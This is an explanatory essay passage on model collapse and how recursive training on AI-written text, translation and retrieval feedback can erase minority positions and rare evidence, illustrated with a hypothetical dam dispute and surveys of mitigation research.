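In August 2026, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text, compared with 17.0% of pages without English. That second average may not reflect the share in small languages. The open detector identified only 36% of AI writing in non-English benchmark texts, and the benchmark's AI texts came from models of around 2023. Of the non-English pages in the sample, 55.5% are in languages that none of the benchmarks cover. If the detector identifies AI text in some language at only half the rate the correction assumes, the true share in that language would be about twice the estimate.

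AI-generated text can also outnumber human writing much more easily in a small language. Suppose people have written 20,000 web pages in a language, and one enthusiast adds 100 machine-translated pages a day. After a year, the machine-translated pages make up about 65% of the total. The same 36,500 pages would be less than 0.01% of the English-only pages in an average crawl. The risk is greatest where a single site, such as a small Wikipedia edition, supplies much of the language's text, because a few editors can then change most of the corpus.

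Translation affects views differently from ordinary recursive training, because a translated page brings in views from the language it was first written in. Suppose that 40% of the human-written pages in a small language oppose a dam on local land, but only 1% of the English pages about the dam do. If 65% of the small-language pages about the dam are translations from English, opposition falls to about 15% of them, even if every sentence is translated perfectly.

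Jarvis and colleagues argue that these communities have the fewest ways to repair the damage. The obvious remedy is to collect new human text, but they cite an estimate that, at fair wages, the text in a typical training set would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Synthetic text is cheaper, so a community short of data has a reason to use it. They illustrate the effect of mixing the two with the regression theory of Dohmatob and colleagues. In that model, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but 100 times as much if 10% is synthetic. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theory may be pessimistic, since the result depends on an assumed quality for the synthetic data.

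Their other reasons are specific to language. Models often learn small languages through patterns those languages share with large ones, so repeated training could degrade the small languages first. Languages that build long words from many parts, and writers who mix languages or use nonstandard spelling, also produce more rare tokens. These are reasons to expect faster loss of languages and dialects, but they support the claim about minority views only for views that people express mainly in those languages.

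### Why better models don't settle the question

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines benchmark results into an index of model capability, which kept rising through September 2026. This is strong evidence against the popular version of model collapse, in which AI text on the web makes each new model worse than the last.

Good benchmark scores are much weaker evidence against the loss of minority views. Benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with agreed answers, such as mathematics or programming problems. A model that never mentioned the opposition to the dam would lose no points on them. In the biography experiment, the gender gap widened at first while general-knowledge scores hardly changed.

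The gains also come from a period when models had limited exposure to AI text. At the start of 2025, about 11% of the pages in the newest crawl contained AI text, based on Visokay and colleagues' growth rates. Across all crawls since 2019, the share was about 4%, on the same rough assumptions as before. In a model trained on such a mixture, gains from more computing power, better training methods or better filtering could hide a small loss from the AI text.

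Capability gains are still relevant, because a model that learns from fewer examples should reproduce a rare position's share more accurately, bringing its retention factor closer to 1 before tuning. Wright and colleagues measured a growing variety of claims, which is more direct evidence than a benchmark score, although their measure barely captures rare views.

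## Whether a lost position can be recovered

The last step in the claim about minority views is that the loss is permanent. This is exactly true if each model trains only on the previous model's output, starts with no other knowledge, and gives zero probability to anything its training text lacks. An item missing from one generation's text is then in an absorbing state, meaning it can never return.

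Real training violates all three assumptions, and some old text and old opinions survive outside the training loop. How much can be recovered depends on where the content still exists and whether it is a position, an argument or a piece of evidence.

### When a model can write what it never read

Neural networks rarely give any text a probability of zero, so in the earlier example the opposition to the dam came back with about ten documents in a million. How far it recovers depends on the retention factor, s. With s = 1, the position would gain about ten documents per generation and need roughly 1,000 generations to get back to 1%. With s = 0.5, it would stop growing at about 20 documents, or one in 50,000, because each generation would then lose as many as the model adds.

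### What reasoning can rebuild

A model can restore a position or argument in this way only by working it out from premises that remain in the corpus. "Do not build the dam" follows from the proposal to build it. The silt argument takes a few more steps. Rivers carry silt, silt sinks in still water, and a reservoir is still water, so it slowly fills with silt. General writing about rivers contains these premises, even if no document mentions this valley.

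The thirty-year figure is different because it depends on the old survey. Suppose the reservoir would hold 60 million cubic meters, and the survey implies that 2 million cubic meters of silt would settle there each year, filling it in thirty years. A model could redo the division but could not recover the 2 million, so the recovered argument would show only that the reservoir will fill up eventually. Supporters of the dam could accept that without changing their minds.

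Surveyors could measure the river again, but their result would be new evidence from outside the corpus. It wouldn't fully replace the old record, because nobody can now measure how much silt the river carried decades ago.

Some arguments depend on premises that few people share. Suppose a few families oppose a dam because the valley floor contains unmarked graves, a fact recorded only in one parish newsletter. If the newsletter disappeared, a model could still suggest that there might be graves, as it could for any valley, but it couldn't establish that there are. Without that evidence, the argument would lose its force.

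In the debate study by Kim and colleagues, models asked for variety made most of the main arguments that people had made. The debates may have been in the models' training data, so this doesn't show that the models rebuilt those arguments. A better test would be to remove every statement of an argument from a training corpus, train a model on the rest and then ask it for objections.

### Remedies inside the loop

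Some researchers try to slow the losses by changing how a model learns from a contaminated corpus. In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) try to keep small probabilities from shrinking toward zero. As the model trains on its corpus, it also trains on its own output, sampled at a temperature above 1 so that unlikely options appear more often.

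Benati and colleagues first tested this on a toy system that moves among ten symbols with fixed probabilities. Each generation added new output, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, to all the earlier data. Over 5,000 generations, the ordinary model drifted toward a state in which each symbol always leads to the same next symbol. The extra training stopped the drift, but the model then moved among the symbols more freely than the original system did. They warn that a stable result isn't necessarily correct.

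The method slowed a language model's decline but didn't stop it. After 15 generations of GPT-2 training on text sampled at a temperature of 0.8, perplexity was about 980 with the extra training and about 1,960 without it. In a smaller language model whose training set kept all earlier data, the error rose about 90 times as fast at a temperature of 0.7 as at 1. This supports the earlier calculation that keeping earlier data doesn't offset selection by itself.

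Raising the sampling temperature makes neglected views appear more often, but it does the same for mistakes. At a temperature of 1.5, a position with a 1% share in a two-way choice would appear in about 4.5% of samples, and so would a factual error with the same share. An option with a probability of zero would stay at zero, because changing the temperature only raises each probability to a power.

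Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, observed that a fine-tuned model gives higher probabilities to its own output than to unseen text. Their training objective therefore ignores every token the model already gives a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9. The model learns only from the less predictable tokens, which are more likely to come from the tail of the distribution.

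The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma with about one billion parameters each in six stages. At each stage after the first, the latest model regenerated all the earlier text and the researchers added a new batch of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. To test whether a model retained facts, they gave it the start of a passage and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to a true continuation than to a false one. Guessing would score 50%.

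Shabgahi and colleagues counted a model as failed when its score on the first batch of text, which models had regenerated most often, dropped below 75%. Models failed between the first and second regeneration with standard training, and after about three with the new objective. The abstract gives this as a 2.3-fold improvement, but the conclusion gives 1.7. The differences were smaller in the last stage, where the Llama model scored 71.4% across all the Wikipedia text with the new objective and 69.2% without it.

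*FORTIFAI* can therefore help models keep facts longer while some text still states them. It can't restore a missing fact, because the objective only changes the weight of tokens in the training text. It may not help a minority position much either, though the researchers didn't measure opinions. An essay against the dam contains many predictable phrases, and the objective skips them just as it does in an essay for the dam. The threshold also has to be chosen carefully. In the researchers' simulation with a bell-shaped distribution, a threshold of 0.85 delayed the loss of variance, but at 0.80 the variance could grow without limit.

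Le argues that every remedy that works brings in information from outside the training loop. One such remedy is a verifier, a program that checks synthetic text before a model trains on it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) lists verifiers among the common defenses. Le cites a finding that a verifier can improve a model only up to the verifier's own level. A verifier could reject a muddled version of the silt argument, but it couldn't confirm the surveyors' figure without access to the survey.

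### Old models and living people

An older model's weights are one outside source of lost positions. In Le's experiments, models that restarted from pretrained weights kept more rare words than expected from drift. That source is gradually lost if each generation instead continues from the previous one's weights. In Le's test on recent research abstracts, models that continued this way gave rare words about 0.44 times the probability that models trained only on fresh text did. That ratio was still falling by about 7% per generation, whereas the ratio for restarted models had leveled off at 0.62.

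A developer who keeps a copy of an old model could therefore prompt it for the case against the dam and add the answers to a new corpus. This would probably recover the position and might also recover the silt argument. The old model might also produce a figure for the silt, but without either report, nobody could tell whether it was the surveyors' number.

People who still oppose the dam are a better source of the position, since they can restate it in new documents and add their own reasons. Their influence depends on what other people publish and preserve. *Technohybridism* (2026) separates the closed training loop from an open social loop, in which people and institutions select which machine-written text lasts. The social loop can change a community's language even if no developer retrains a model. If the dam's opponents stop writing, or editors stop publishing them, their view can fade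 from new human writing too.

### Retrieval as a way back

Many chatbots now search the web and add the pages they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This can supply information missing from the model's weights. If a page with the silt survey is online and the search finds it, the chatbot can give the exact figure and link to the source. Retrieval can't recover a page that no longer exists, and the search may miss pages that are still online.

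*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) tested what happens when a model's search returns articles based on its earlier answers. The researchers did not retrain any model. They used 1,019 questions, such as which video games are the best of all time, and started with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI summaries had cited. In each round, the model answered the question ten times from the pages provided. It then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, which became sources for later rounds.

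The experiment had three versions. The table gives the share of questions on which the answers had collapsed in the first and last rounds with GPT-5.2 Chat. For questions that compare named things, collapse means that all ten answers named the same things. For other questions, such as how to improve a personal brand, it means that the two answers in every sampled pair were paraphrases of each other.

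| What happens to the sources in each round | Rounds | Comparison questions, first to last round | Other questions, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's articles replace all of them | 10 | 3% to 88% | 30% to 91% |
| One article replaces one original page | 20 | 3% to 88% | 21% to 95% |
| One article joins a pool, and a search picks ten passages | 30 | 2% to 77% | 32% to 75% |

Of all 1,528 runs, including those with Gemini and Claude models, 79.6% ended in collapse. Without the model's own articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would explain. After one of the model's articles replaced a single source, 23% of the comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 29% after its articles replaced every source.

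The models relied heavily on their own articles. In the second version, GPT-5.2 Chat cited 38.9% of the articles it had written, 9.4% of the original pages that a detector classed as AI-generated and 7.4% of the human-written ones. Part of the difference arose because the model's articles answered the question more directly. Among sources with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the rates were still 38.2% for its own articles and 13.3% for the original pages. Druck and Smith can't tell whether the content or the style of the articles explains the remaining difference.

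Items named in few of the first ten answers were the most likely to disappear, but even items named in all ten dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time. Nine runs of the same question ended with different items surviving. Chance changes the results quickly here because the answers depend on about ten sources rather than millions of documents.

This kind of loss is reversible in principle, because the model's weights never changed and, in the search version, the original pages stayed in the pool. Deleting the model's articles would restore the starting conditions if someone could identify them. Druck and Smith suggest filtering out AI text, removing near-duplicates from search results or instructing models to favor variety, but they tested none of these. A filter for AI text would miss an article that a person wrote by hand from a chatbot's answer.

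The experiment exaggerates the risk in some respects. Nobody else published anything during the runs, and the articles went straight into the sources. Most questions asked for lists of products, places or people, so the results don't show how a contested political view would fare. Druck and Smith don't claim that RAG collapse is already happening. They work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking chatbot prompts.

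### Why one reinsertion does not last

Suppose an editor finds 10,000 documents opposing the dam in an old archive and puts them back into a corpus of a million, restoring the position's original 1% share. If the filters, decoding and tuning that removed the position stay the same, its share will fall again. The table assumes that model output replaces the corpus in each generation.

| Retention factor | Documents left after 5 generations | Documents left after 20 generations | New documents needed per generation to stay at 10,000 |
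|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | about 9,000 | about 6,700 | about 200 |
| 0.9 | about 5,900 | about 1,200 | about 1,000 |
| 0.5 | about 310 | fewer than 1 | about 5,000 |

Le's equation also implies that coverage settles at zero, however high it started, if copying loses anything and fresh text supplies nothing. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that also requires a lasting share of real data, rather than a one-time addition.

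Weakening the selection would reduce this burden. That might mean replacing a filter that favors typical text or sampling at a temperature closer to 1.

Evidence doesn't need a share of the corpus the way a position does. One copy of the silt survey in a library or archive outside the loop is enough, provided the institution preserves it and someone can find it. A record reinserted once can therefore last, although a position usually won't.

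### How anyone would know what is missing

Someone has to notice that a position is gone before anyone can restore it. A corpus that has lost all opposition to a dam looks the same as one in which nobody ever opposed the dam. Druck and Smith make a similar point about search results, where a lack of variety sometimes reflects real agreement. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* reports that performance on rare names and subjects deteriorates early, so a decline there is a useful warning sign. But checking for it requires a list of rare items taken from text older than the loss.

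Ordinary quality checks, such as measuring the accuracy of answers, can miss a change in most of the sources. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and gradually added up to 20 AI-written articles per question. When the articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten search results. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with a conventional keyword search and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked the results. The articles combined material from the original pages, so they usually supported the right answer.

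A researcher could list the positions, arguments and measurements in all the pages about the dam from a 2019 crawl, then look for each one in a current corpus. A 2019 crawl is a useful baseline because pages saved before the release of ChatGPT contain little model-written text. The comparison would still miss anything the crawl didn't capture.

Archives are incomplete. Graham (2026), in *A Thank You to Journalists Supporting the Wayback Machine*, writes that the Internet Archive's public collection holds more than a trillion saved web pages. He cites a Pew study in which about a quarter of the pages sampled from the previous decade had disappeared. According to an analysis by the Archive's staff, the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15% of the lost pages. If so, about a fifth of the sampled pages are neither online nor in that archive.

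Publishers are also limiting what the Archive can save. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026) reports that many of the sites belong to five of the seven largest local news companies in the United States. Major publishers that blocked the Archive earlier said they feared AI companies would take training data from it, but no publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that this has happened. A record such as the silt survey is likely to appear in local news, so these gaps affect evidence that appears in few places. Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026) notes that news outlets generally still allow paid archives such as ProQuest and LexisNexis to index their articles, so the record may survive, but fewer people will be able to search it.

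The Archive's terms allow only scholarship and research, and it restricts bulk downloads. A historian could use it to find the missing survey, but a developer couldn't simply copy the collection to rebalance a training corpus. Common Crawl's old scans are easier to use for that purpose.

Provenance tools, which record where a text came from, would make archives less necessary for new documents. Some developers could add watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify model output, but Shabgahi and colleagues say few have adopted them. Yu and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, checking pages before a search engine indexes them and flagging fluent text that cites few sources. Such a filter could also flag a resident's personal account of the valley, which may cite no sources.

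Le's mathematical model of people who either trust an AI or do their own research suggests why easy access to sources matters. If people can also check the AI's answers at a cost of 0.05, and do the research only when an answer is wrong, the AI's accuracy settles at about 93% instead of 70%. When research has a cost of 0.3, checking is worthwhile only if its cost is below 0.21. The model assumes that people always have something to check against, which for the silt figure would have to be one of the two old reports or an archived copy.
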